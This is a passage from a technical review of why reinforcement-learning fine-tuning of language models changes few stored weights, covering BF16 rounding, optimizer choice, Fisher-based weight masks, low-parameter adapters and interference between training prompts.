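Mukherjee and colleagues favour an explanation based on near-policy data, meaning answers that the model already considers likely. If the model would have written something close to the training answer anyway, it needs little adjustment. On-policy RL uses near-policy data automatically. DPO can use it too, if developers first run SFT on the same data.

The usual pattern sometimes reverses, with sparse updates from SFT and dense ones from DPO, which supports the idea. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91 percent of the weights unchanged in one case, and 69.4 percent in another that alternated between sampling and training. DPO on outside data, without that preparatory SFT, left only about 7 percent of the Zephyr model's weights unchanged.

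The public models being compared differ in their base model and probably their learning rate, as well as their data. The learning rate is a serious alternative explanation, since Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report that raising it makes most of the sparsity disappear, which they attribute to rounding. Near-policy data is a plausible cause of the sparsity, but the reversals don't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

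If this explanation is right, near-policy training would produce updates that are small as well as sparse. A small update does less harm to other prompts no matter how its changes are distributed, so a finding that sparse runs interfere less would be expected whether or not separation reduces interference.

### Sparsity and earlier abilities

The same problem affects Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that RL preserves earlier abilities because it changes so few weights. They did not test this, since none of their experiments measures performance on abilities outside the RL training.

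*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, many times with different settings, and measured the damage to its performance on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, RL did much less damage than SFT. But repeating the training with 32-bit weights gave identical performance with no sparsity in the weight updates. The earlier abilities therefore can't have been protected by most stored weights staying exactly the same.

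The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence, predicted forgetting. In an image-classification experiment small enough to run to completion, KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent.

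Shenfeld and colleagues also tested RL's use of on-policy data separately from its use of wrong answers. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. The milder forgetting therefore seems to come from on-policy data, and Mukherjee and colleagues had attributed sparsity to nearly the same thing. Near-policy training could produce both the sparse updates and the mild forgetting without either causing the other. This evidence concerns abilities the model had before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how prompts within one run affect each other.

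### Weights that changed and changed back

One result from the PRIME run does cover changes within a single training run. About 72 percent of the weights never changed, 20 percent ended with different values, and 8 percent, more than a quarter of those that ever changed, returned to their starting values by the end.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the 8 percent as weights whose gradients cancelled out. This cancellation could be a sign of conflict between prompts. If one batch of problems pushes a weight up and a later batch pushes it down by the same amount, the weight returns to its old value, and the model may lose something it had gained from the first batch.

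Noise would produce the same pattern. GRPO and PRIME estimate each gradient from a few sampled answers, so a single prompt's gradient for a weight can change sign when the answers are resampled. If the weight's master copy is near a rounding boundary, small fluctuations can flip the rounded weight to the neighbouring value and back. The model may also have learned a habit early in training and dropped it later, with the gradients from all prompts agreeing each time.

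Distinguishing conflict from noise would require recording each prompt's gradient on those weights several times. If prompts conflict, some would consistently push a given weight up and others down, whereas with noise the gradient's sign would vary even for a single prompt.

The 8 percent isn't an upper limit on how much conflict there was, either. Training averages the gradients of all the prompts in a batch before it changes any weights, so if half the batch pushes a weight up and half pushes it down equally hard, the weight doesn't change and is counted in the 72 percent. A weight can also change even though some prompts steadily push it the other way, which would place it in the 20 percent. Conflict could be common in all three groups or rare in all three, and we can't determine which by counting stored values.

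## Measurements of how much of the sparsity comes from rounding

Several groups have measured both the stored BF16 weights and their 32-bit master copies, mostly because they wanted to send less data from the computers that train a model to the ones that generate its answers. Their results show at what point in training the sparsity appears, which limits what can be inferred about interference from an unchanged weight.

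### Dense gradients, sparse stored changes

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with GRPO on competition mathematics: three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Each run took 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. Almost every gradient entry was non-zero, yet about 99 percent of the BF16 weights did not change in a typical step, and more than 98 percent did not change even in the least sparse steps.

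Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the 32-bit master weights with their BF16 copies in a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. On average, an update changed 99.5 percent of the master weights but only 0.6 percent of the BF16 copies, so rounding accounts for nearly all of the sparsity of a single update. The share of weights changed was 2.4 percent in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, and 0.07 percent in the coarser 8-bit FP8.

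The size of Adam's steps explains this. Adam divides a weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. A step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is more than |w|/256 only for weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude. In the five models, 95 to 98 percent of the weights were larger than that, and the median magnitude was between 0.010 and 0.018.

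Weight size alone therefore predicts that a step will leave 95 to 98 percent of weights unchanged, slightly less than the measured 99 percent. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the difference partly to master weights that are far from a rounding boundary, and partly to gradients that keep changing sign, which shrinks Adam's running average of the gradient and so its step. They did not measure how common these sign changes were.

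If rounding explains the sparsity, a higher learning rate should make updates less sparse. Gao and Gao found this when they varied the learning rate, although rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable. They also saw the effect within runs. As the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100 percent to about 98, then settled between 99 and 99.5. For a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, they calculated that 0.13 percent of weights should change per step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and 0.3 to 0.7 percent at 10⁻⁶. They measured 0.4 to 0.5 percent at 10⁻⁶.

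### A weight of 0.02, step by step

The threshold |w|/256 is approximate because the gap between neighbouring BF16 values doubles at each power of two and stays constant in between. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), rounding always erases a change to a stored BF16 weight w if the change is smaller than |w|/512, and for some weights it erases changes of up to |w|/256.

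Take a weight stored as 0.02. In this range, BF16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122, apart. The master copy starts at the stored value and has to move half a gap, 0.000061, before it rounds to the next one. If every step moves it by 0.000003 in the same direction, that takes

0.000061 / 0.000003 ≈ 20.3

steps, so the stored value changes at step 21. The rule of thumb gives 0.02/256 ≈ 0.000078, or 26 steps. Even a step at Adam's theoretical limit, ten times the learning rate under the default settings, would not change this weight on its own.

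The same steady update would change a stored weight of 0.001 at the second step and a stored weight of 0.1 only at the 82nd. All three master copies move equally fast, but the stored values change at different times because the weights differ in size. A weight's size need not be related to how much a prompt depends on it.

This example assumes that training keeps a master copy of the weights. The robot-control models in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning* had none, so each step started from the rounded value and small updates were lost permanently. With a master copy, rounding only delays small updates. Miahi and Belilovsky checked that this delay is enough to produce the sparsity. In a 1.5-billion-weight model with 32-bit master weights, more than 99.4 percent of the BF16 values stayed the same at each step.

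### From single steps to whole runs

After its first change, the weight of 0.02 needs about 41 more steps to cross a full gap and change again. Over 400 steps in the same direction, its master copy moves by 0.0012 and its stored value changes ten times. A model made only of such weights would have an average per-step sparsity of 97.5 percent, because each weight keeps its value in 390 of the 400 steps. Its sparsity over the whole run would be zero, because every weight would end at a different value. Per-step sparsity near 99 percent is therefore compatible with almost any sparsity over a whole run.

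Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) measured the early part of this accumulation in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and compared its weights with the starting checkpoint. They found that 99.42 percent of the weights were unchanged after one step and 98.84 percent after four.

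Whole runs stay as sparse as they do because the same weights keep changing. If 0.45 percent of the weights changed at each step and none changed twice, every weight would have changed after about 220 steps. But *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the weights of Qwen3 1.7B were unchanged after a GRPO run of about 270 steps. Hu and colleagues found that, in a typical weight matrix, about three quarters of the weights that changed at the tenth update of their run had already changed at least once, although less than a tenth of all weights could have changed by then.

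Small weights would change repeatedly because they quickly cross the gaps between representable values, and so would weights whose master copies hover around a rounding boundary. Repeated changes are therefore not good evidence that training needs those particular weights.

| Measurement | Copy and test for a change | Interval | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 32-bit, exact | One update | 0.5% |
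| Hu and colleagues | BF16, exact | One update | 99.4% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | BF16, exact | One step | About 99% |
| Nazemi and colleagues | BF16, exact | First four steps | 98.8% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, AdamW on mathematics | BF16, differences up to 10⁻⁵ ignored | Whole run | 91% |
| Zhu and colleagues, public RL models | BF16, effectively exact | Whole run | 36–92% |

The fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which the 2025 checkpoint comparisons also used, can miss changes in small weights. It therefore overstates sparsity among the weights that change most easily. In an extreme case given by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ passes more than a hundred BF16 values but still counts as unchanged. They avoid this by using a relative tolerance of one part in a thousand, which is smaller than the relative gap between any two adjacent BF16 values.

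### Training with less rounding, or none

Shenfeld and colleagues found that pure 32-bit training removed the sparsity without changing performance. So rounding is necessary for the sparsity over whole runs too, at least in their setting.

An exact comparison in 32 bits counts every change, however small. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, could make nearly every master weight count as changed even if the changes didn't help with the prompts. A dense 32-bit update therefore doesn't establish that the changes hidden by rounding matter. Testing whether they do requires running the model with them.

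Gao and Gao compared a model running on 32-bit weights with one running on rounded weights, using 64 logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. A single optimizer step raised the 32-bit model's accuracy from 17 to 84 percent, while the rounded model stayed at 19 percent through three steps. Together, the changes hidden by rounding were large enough to transform the model's behaviour on these puzzles. In longer runs, they estimate that the rounded model lagged the master copy by 50 to 150 steps.

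The two copies can also perform differently at the end of training. Gao and Gao report cases in which the saved 32-bit model scored 12 to 50 points below its rounded version. Researchers measuring interference therefore have to specify which copy they evaluate, because one copy may do badly on a prompt that seems unharmed in the other.

Nazemi and colleagues varied the amount of rounding by comparing FP16 with BF16. For the same weight, the gaps between representable values are one eighth as wide in FP16 as in BF16. After four steps, training in FP16 had changed about eight times as many weights, 9.2 percent compared with 1.2 percent. It also reached a given reward in fewer steps. Doubling the learning rate let BF16 catch up, but at the higher reward levels the KL divergence of the model's output probabilities from those of the starting model was then about 1.5 times as large.

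Doubling the learning rate helps updates survive rounding as much as halving the gaps between representable values, so the BF16 run with the higher learning rate probably still changed far fewer weights per step than the FP16 run. If so, the run that changed fewer weights disturbed the model's outputs more, although both runs reached equal reward. This is evidence against measuring disturbance by the number of changed weights, though Nazemi and colleagues did not test performance on other tasks.

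### The three-gate account

Rounding hides small weight changes, but the training before it determines which changes are large enough to appear. Zhu and colleagues propose that three "gates" control which ones do.

The first is a limit on how far one update can change the model's output probabilities. On-policy RL reweights answers that the model already gives, and most versions also clip the gain from shifting a token's probability, so each step is small in KL divergence. If a step's divergence is at most K, and every direction it uses has a curvature of at least μ, its length satisfies approximately

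‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Curvature here means how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in a direction. For the same K, a step can go ten times as far in a direction with curvature 1 as in one with curvature 100.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues argue that it steers the limited step away from each matrix's principal directions, the few that carry most of its strength, and towards directions of low curvature. The third gate is rounding, which hides small changes in the parts of the model that training doesn't favour and so makes the existing bias look like sparsity. They describe rounding as an amplifier of the sparsity rather than its cause, because the optimizer stores its own values in 32 bits.

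If the second gate works as described, it steers updates toward directions that barely affect the model's outputs. Such updates would interfere little with other prompts, even if they changed every weight. The inequality doesn't establish that updates follow these directions, because it only limits how far an update can go in any given direction. The reward determines where the update points, and a prompt may need a change in a sharply curved direction.

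Zhu and colleagues support the account by comparing public models. RL barely rotated the principal directions or changed their strengths, while SFT changed both much more. The pattern also held for models trained to use tools and for models trained on preferences. But the theorems that Zhu and colleagues cite imply that any sufficiently small update leaves a matrix's strongest directions nearly intact, and the comparisons don't match RL and SFT updates for size.

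Rounding alone could also produce much of the pattern reported earlier, in which RL changed small weights more often than chance and principal weights less often. It could help explain why training only the principal half of the weights changed the model's outputs most slowly.

The test that disrupts the geometry is similarly ambiguous. As described earlier, overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the layers that Zhu and colleagues rotated. But rotation mixes large and small weights, so it also changes where updates survive rounding. Overlap would fall whether the geometry had steered the gradients or weight size had determined which updates survived rounding.

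An experiment with adapters avoids most of this difficulty. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, and its variant PiSSA starts them in the principal directions. At learning rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, well above those of full RL fine-tuning, PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed earlier at the higher rates. This fits the claim that RL works poorly along principal directions, but it doesn't establish that ordinary RL avoids them. Comparing how far the master copies of principal and other weights of equal size moved would separate the effect of rounding from any tendency of RL to steer updates away from principal weights.

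### Replacing Adam with SGD

The choice of optimizer also affects which changes survive rounding. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) only multiplies each gradient entry by the learning rate, so a weight whose gradient is a hundred times another's moves a hundred times as far. Adam moves both weights by about the same amount when their gradients are steady.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared SGD, SGD with momentum, SGD with adaptive step sizes, and AdamW, which uses both, in GRPO training on mathematics. Momentum averages recent gradients, and adaptive step sizes divide each update by the gradient's typical size.

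| Optimizer | Adaptive steps | Momentum | Unchanged, Qwen3 8B | Unchanged, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 91.30% | 91.09% |
| RMSProp | Yes | No | 86.47% | 86.43% |
| SGD with momentum | No | Yes | 99.99% | 99.94% |
| SGD | No | No | 99.99% | 99.94% |

The sparsity depends on whether the optimizer adapts the step size for each weight. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that AdamW, by dividing each weight's gradient by its typical size, makes the steps from small gradients large enough to survive rounding, while SGD leaves them too small. SGD did need a much larger learning rate than AdamW, but a larger rate scales all the steps equally and so preserves their relative sizes.

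SGD learned about as well as AdamW. On six mathematics and science tests with long answers, the 8-billion-weight model averaged 70.0 percent with SGD and 69.5 percent with AdamW, while the smaller model averaged 56.8 percent with SGD and 58.2 percent with AdamW. In a separate 500-step run on puzzles whose difficulty rises with the model's skill, SGD still left 99.8 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 86.7 percent for AdamW. The figures for unchanged weights use the tolerance of 10⁻⁵, so they may miss changes to some small weights, and almost all of the 32-bit copies may have changed.

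The comparison is useful for testing the concentration view because the weights that SGD visibly changes are those with large or persistent gradients relative to their size. If prompts compete for a few important weights, the competition should be easiest to find among these. But equal average scores don't show whether SGD causes less interference, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not report which problems each model became able or unable to solve.

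The cosine similarity between a new gradient and the accumulated momentum was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. Successive RL gradients therefore had almost no common direction overall, and the gradients for many weights probably changed sign from step to step. The reason could be conflict between prompts or just noise, as with the weights that changed and then changed back.

### Where disagreements between prompts end up

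Conflicts between prompts arise in their gradients, which are dense, and training adds these gradients together before rounding. Two prompts' gradients can therefore point in opposite directions on nearly any weight, including weights whose stored values never change. Sparse changes in the stored weights are not evidence that the prompts' gradients acted on separate weights, and the rounding that makes the changes sparse can't have concentrated the conflicts in a few weights.

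Rounding does affect when interference appears. The outputs of a model that runs on BF16 weights change only when its stored weights change. When the weight of 0.02 moves, it jumps a full gap, as much as about 41 single steps. Suppose that 20 batches of algebra problems have pushed it upward without changing its stored value, and the next batch, of geometry problems, adds the last small push needed. A comparison of the model before and after that batch would attribute the whole jump to geometry. Someone who measures the effect of one prompt's update on the rounded model can therefore attribute harm to the wrong prompt.

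Over a longer run, rounding favours weights that training pushes consistently in one direction. Take the weight of 0.02 again and suppose that each batch pushes it up or down by 0.000003, independently of the others:

- If every batch pushes it up, the stored value changes at step 21.
- If 60 percent of batches push it up and 40 percent push it down, the master copy moves up by about 0.00024 over 400 steps, or two gaps. The stored value almost certainly changes.
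- If the batches divide evenly, the typical distance after 400 steps is √400 × 0.000003 = 0.00006, about half a gap. The weight ends with its original stored value about 70 percent of the time.

The even division could come from two groups of prompts that would benefit from opposite changes to the weight, with the stronger group varying at random from batch to batch. It could also come from a weight that doesn't matter for any prompt. The gradient of such a weight still contains random noise, which Adam scales up to steps of ordinary size unless the noise is smaller than the constant Adam adds to its denominator. With steps of ordinary size, both kinds of weight would wander in the same way and would usually look unchanged.

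So a weight may stay unchanged because changing it would help on no prompt, or because different prompts push it in opposite directions. This is an inference from how Adam and rounding work, and none of the measurements above tests it. In the second case, each group of prompts cancels an improvement that the other would have made, so the unchanged weight is not evidence that prompts don't interfere, as the separation view assumes. This interference would be easy to overlook because it would appear as a missing gain instead of a fall in accuracy.

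One way to test the inference is to divide the training prompts into groups and train a separate copy of the model on each, using several seeds and recording the 32-bit weights. A weight that is irrelevant to every group would move in different directions from seed to seed. A contested weight would consistently rise for one group and fall for another, but stay near its starting value when the model trains on the groups together. A random split could put prompts with opposing effects in the same group, so the groups would have to be chosen carefully. Repeatedly measuring the gradient for each prompt, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem but require more computation.

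A different experiment could test whether rounding itself reduces interference between prompts by training one model with ordinary rounding and another with stochastic rounding, on the same prompts in the same order. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring BF16 values at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the master weight, so small changes can affect the model immediately instead of only after they accumulate past a rounding threshold. One could then compare which problems each model can no longer solve when their average accuracy is equal. Matching the accuracy is necessary because Nazemi and colleagues found that stochastic rounding speeds up learning.

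Average accuracy so far shows little sign of such protection. Gao and Gao compared ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding or a related unbiased method in 25 pairs of runs, computing the training loss on the same rounded copy that generated the answers. Accuracy was more than a point higher with the unbiased method in 18 pairs, within a point in six and lower in one. If ordinary rounding had been preventing serious interference, replacing it should have lowered accuracy more often, although the average could still rise while the model failed some problems it previously solved.

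## Training only the weights to which the model's outputs are most sensitive

Before any training, one can measure how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. This is a more direct way to find the weights a prompt depends on than looking at stored changes, which are a poor guide. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) used such a measure, the diagonal Fisher, to predict which weights would have large gradients, and then trained only the most sensitive weights. The results bear on the concentration view, according to which prompts should compete for a few highly sensitive weights.

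### The diagonal Fisher and its bound on the gradient

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The score of weight i is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as the weight rises:

hᵢ(x, y) = ∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ

The diagonal Fisher is the mean squared score, averaged over prompts and over answers sampled from the model itself:

Fᵢ = E[hᵢ(x, y)²]

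It depends on the model and the prompts, but not on any reward. Its link to the gradient takes three steps. For a reward r, the gradient of the expected reward is

gᵢ = E[r hᵢ]

For any one prompt, the scores average to zero over the model's answers, because the answers' probabilities always sum to 1 and raising some must lower others. Subtracting the prompt's mean reward r̄ from every reward therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

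gᵢ = E[(r − r̄) hᵢ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-square values. So

|gᵢ| ≤ √E[(r − r̄)²] × √Fᵢ

The first factor, the scale of the learning signal, is about 0.43 for a prompt that the model solves a quarter of the time, as in the earlier GRPO example. If one weight's Fisher value is 10,000 times smaller than another's, the limit on its gradient is 100 times smaller.

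Zhang and colleagues derive the same bound for SFT, where the signal's scale grows with the mismatch between the training answers and those the model would have written. This fits the earlier finding that SFT produces sparse updates on near-policy data and dense ones on outside data.

The bound guarantees that a weight with a low Fisher value has a small expected gradient, but a weight with a high value can still have a gradient of zero if the answers it makes more likely earn no more reward than the others. Adam moves weights by similar distances whatever the size of their gradients, so a weight with a low Fisher value may still move, but a small move will barely affect the model's answers to these prompts.

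### Tea, coffee and insensitive weights

Zhang and colleagues break the Fisher value down by token to explain why it is low for so many weights. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. At each position in an answer, a weight's token-level Fisher value is the variance of its effect on the logits, with each token counted according to its probability. The weight's full Fisher value is the expected sum of these variances over the answer.

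The paper's example is the text "She drank a cup of", which could continue with "tea" or "coffee". A weight that raises both words' logits equally has little effect on which one the model picks. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for "tea", 0.39 for "coffee" and 0.01 for "gravel". If a weight raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" at rate 1 and doesn't change that of "gravel", the variance of these rates, weighted by the words' probabilities, is about 0.01. For a weight that raises "tea" at rate 1 and lowers "coffee" at rate 1, the variance is about 0.95. The first weight's variance is small because the model has already nearly ruled out "gravel". If all three words were equally likely, it would be 0.22, because the weight would help decide between the drinks and gravel.

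To test whether likely tokens respond alike, Zhang and colleagues computed the variance twice, once with the model's own probabilities and once with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. Averaged over all weights, the variance under the model's probabilities was 16 percent of the equal-probability variance before RL and 4 percent after 1,000 updates. This fits their explanation, but the model's confidence alone could also produce it, because if the model gives one token a probability of 0.95, the variance is small even when a weight moves the other logits very differently.

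### Where the large gradients are

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on mathematics problems with a GRPO variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. They estimated Fisher values from one answer to each of 800 problems, and gradients from eight answers to each of 300 different problems. Before training, the top 1 percent of weights by Fisher value contained 47.40 percent of the top 1 percent by gradient, compared with 1 percent expected by chance.

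Part of that agreement may come from sampling noise. A gradient estimated from 2,400 answers contains random error, which is largest for weights with large sensitivity scores, so even random rewards would tend to produce the largest estimated gradients on those weights. Repeating the comparison with shuffled rewards would show how much of the agreement reflects learning.

The sensitive weights also stayed largely the same. After 1,000 updates, 71 to 74 percent of the weights in the initial high-Fisher sets still qualified as high-Fisher, so a set chosen before training remains a reasonable choice throughout the run.

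### Fisher masks and random masks

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the weights inside a mask chosen before training and froze the rest. Some masks contained the weights with the highest Fisher values, and others contained random weights. The model scored 22.65 percent on MATH500 before training and 56.41 percent after training all the weights. Each score below is an average over four training seeds, and the scores for random weights are also averaged over two masks.

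| Weights trained | Accuracy, Fisher mask | Share of full gain | Accuracy, random mask | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65% | 79.98% | 23.21% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 51.41% | 85.21% | 23.90% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 54.00% | 92.87% | 26.42% | 11% |
| 1% | 55.03% | 95.90% | 31.07% | 25% |
| 5% | 56.01% | 98.82% | 47.59% | 74% |

When only 0.1 percent of the weights were trained, about 1.7 million, the result depended almost entirely on which weights were chosen. With 5 percent, random masks recovered about three quarters of the gain. Training a random fifth of the weights might recover even more. The subnetwork retraining described earlier lacked this control.

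All these runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports a very different result for random masks trained at much higher rates. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, trained on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. The learning rate was 10⁻⁴ for the masks and 10⁻⁶ for full training. Of 20 random masks that each covered 1 percent of the weights, nearly all matched or beat full training, although any two overlapped only as much as chance predicts. Performance dropped sharply once the masks covered 0.01 percent of the weights or less.

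The difference in learning rates probably explains much of the disagreement. Moving a weight by δ typically changes the log probability of an answer by about δ√Fᵢ. A random mask selects mostly insensitive weights, so small steps barely change the model's answers, but larger steps can compensate. If this explanation is right, other weights can have the same effect as the sensitive ones but must move further.

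Moving the weights further could cause more interference. If 1 percent of the weights each move 100 times as far as in full training, the update is √0.01 × 100 = 10 times as long. Adewuyi and colleagues expect random masks to cause more forgetting, but they didn't test this. They did see training collapse more often with these masks. But if training almost any random 1 percent of the weights is enough, no one set is indispensable, and different prompts don't have to change the same weights. The concentration view is more plausible for ordinary training, where a single low learning rate favours the sensitive weights.

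### Choosing entries in an adapter

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, made a similar comparison with LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to each weight matrix. They froze A at random values and trained selected entries of B, which starts at zero. They selected entries either by the size of the mean gradient over example problems or by the mean squared gradient, which approximates the diagonal Fisher.

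In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, training only 10,000 selected adapter entries raised accuracy from 9.5 percent to 63 or 64 percent, about the same as training the whole adapter. Training 10,000 random entries raised it only to 9.8 percent. The random masks of Adewuyi and colleagues also failed at about this size, roughly 15,000 weights. The choice of entries mattered less for models that already followed instructions. On MATH500, training random entries raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 43.6 to 50.2 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for the whole adapter.

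Sets selected on different mathematics datasets shared about 30 percent of their entries, compared with the 2.4 percent expected by chance. This is better evidence of shared sensitivity than the overlap between stored changes. The sets were selected before training, when every entry of B was zero, so neither rounding nor differences in weight size can explain why they overlap.

Comparing the two selection methods could also help to locate conflict between prompts. If an entry's gradient is +1 on half the problems and −1 on the other half, its mean squared gradient is 1 and its mean gradient is 0. An entry that ranks high by mean squared gradient and low by mean gradient may therefore be one where prompts conflict, although noisy gradients would produce the same pattern. Both methods favoured the same kinds of matrices and trained about equally well, but these results don't show how many entries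 the prompts pushed in opposite directions.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own answers, as in RL, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of a stronger teacher model. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran distillation and RL from the same checkpoint of Qwen3-8B. Distillation left 51.6 percent of the BF16 weights unchanged and RL left 77.2 percent. The SFT stage that produced the checkpoint had left only 8.1 percent unchanged. With other students, teachers and data, distillation left between 48.6 and 57.1 percent unchanged.

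Training on the model's own answers can therefore change about half the weights. The distillation updates were larger than the RL updates, so more of them survived rounding. Small weights were again more likely to change. The smallest 30 percent accounted for 54 percent of the changes in distillation and 73 percent in RL.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with a 1.7-billion-weight student and a 4-billion-weight teacher. At the start of distillation, the 1 percent of weights with the highest Fisher values included 35.66 percent of the 1 percent with the largest gradients. This overlap rose to 47.86 percent after 20 updates. Training only the 1 percent with the highest Fisher values recovered 99.47 percent of the gain from training all the weights, measured by average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Training randomly chosen sets of the same size left the student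 slightly below its starting accuracy.

The student trained with the 1 percent Fisher mask scored 55.0 percent on pass@8, compared with 47.5 percent for the fully trained student. Full training might have made the student unable to solve some problems that it could still solve after masked training. But the gap is only about two problems out of 30.

### Shared sensitivity and conflict

Fisher values don't depend on the reward, so different rewards on the same prompts tend to act on the same weights. Suppose one reward gives 1 to short answers and 0 to long ones, and another does the reverse. Their gradients are exactly opposite on every weight, and both can be large only where the Fisher value is high, which is the kind of conflict the concentration view describes. But rewards that favour similar answers would also share weights, and their updates would reinforce each other. The Fisher value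 therefore indicates only where interference could be large, not whether it would be harmful.

For prompts that share a reward, the question is whether they are sensitive to the same weights. Applying the gradient bound to prompts A and B separately gives

|gᵢ(A) gᵢ(B)| ≤ s(A) s(B) √(Fᵢ(A) Fᵢ(B))

where s is the standard deviation of a prompt's reward. The left side is the size of weight i's contribution to first-order interference under a plain gradient step. It can be large only if both prompts are sensitive to that weight.

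Averaging Fisher values over prompts doesn't show whether the model's outputs on different prompts are sensitive to the same weights. A weight with a Fisher value of 4 for both prompt A and prompt B has the same average as a weight with 8 for A and 0 for B, but the second weight contributes nothing to interference between them. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 800 problems, so their top 1 percent could contain weights that all the problems share or separate groups of weights for different kinds of problem. Fisher values for individual problems would show which, and the signs of the problems' gradients on any shared weights would then show whether the problems conflict.

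They also did not test whether their masks harm other abilities, leaving that to future work. Results from TaLoS, the method of Iurada and colleagues described earlier, suggest they might. TaLoS trains the least sensitive weights, and it combined separately trained tasks with less damage than a method that selected weights important to each task. If the same holds in RL, a Fisher mask would select the weights that learn fastest and also interfere most.

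### Training a handful of parameters

Updates with far fewer trained numbers show how much mathematics problems can have in common. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which adds a few fixed random patterns to each weight matrix, built from the matrix's strongest directions. Training adjusts only the amount of each pattern, and many matrices share the same amounts. Thirteen trained numbers can therefore change a very large number of weights, so the update has few dimensions but isn't sparse.

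Training 13 parameters with GRPO on competition mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for full training. Scores rose on all six benchmarks. Thirteen parameters are too few for each of thousands of problems to have its own, so most of the gain must come from changes that help many problems at once. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and learned a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. These scores are averages, so some problems may still have got worse.

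Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. The gains were large for Qwen2.5 models and small for most other families, so whether such a simple shared update works well may depend on what the model learned earlier. Both studies tested only mathematics, so they don't show what happened to other abilities.

Sehanobish and Lovering trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and tested it on the harder problems of MATH500. Training the whole adapter lowered MATH500 accuracy from 49.0 to 34.2 percent, while training only 10,000 selected entries raised it to 53.8 percent. The two trained models scored about the same on GSM8K, at 71.9 and 70.6 percent respectively, so less learning doesn't explain the difference. This is some of the better evidence that restricting an update can reduce harm to performance on other problems. It is limited, though,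 because the 7-billion-weight version improved on MATH500 even with the whole adapter, and both tests are mathematics.

In a robotics experiment, training even fewer parameters severely harmed performance on other tasks. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used TinyLoRA and GRPO to make a simulated robot carry bowls higher. The robot's controller has seven billion weights and is built on a language model. They trained between 8 and 384 parameters on two tasks and tested the robot on eight others, where average success fell from 96 percent to between 37 and 76 percent, depending on the number of parameters. With only 8 parameters, the robot carried bowls about 4 millimetres higher on the trained tasks, and average success on the others fell to 64 percent.

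Shrinking the updates restored much of the lost success on the other tasks. With 256 parameters, the full update raised the bowls by 65 millimetres and left success on the other tasks at 54 percent. An update 60 percent as large still raised the bowls by 32 millimetres and left success at 93 percent. The harm therefore grew much faster than the size of the update, as it would if curvature mattered.

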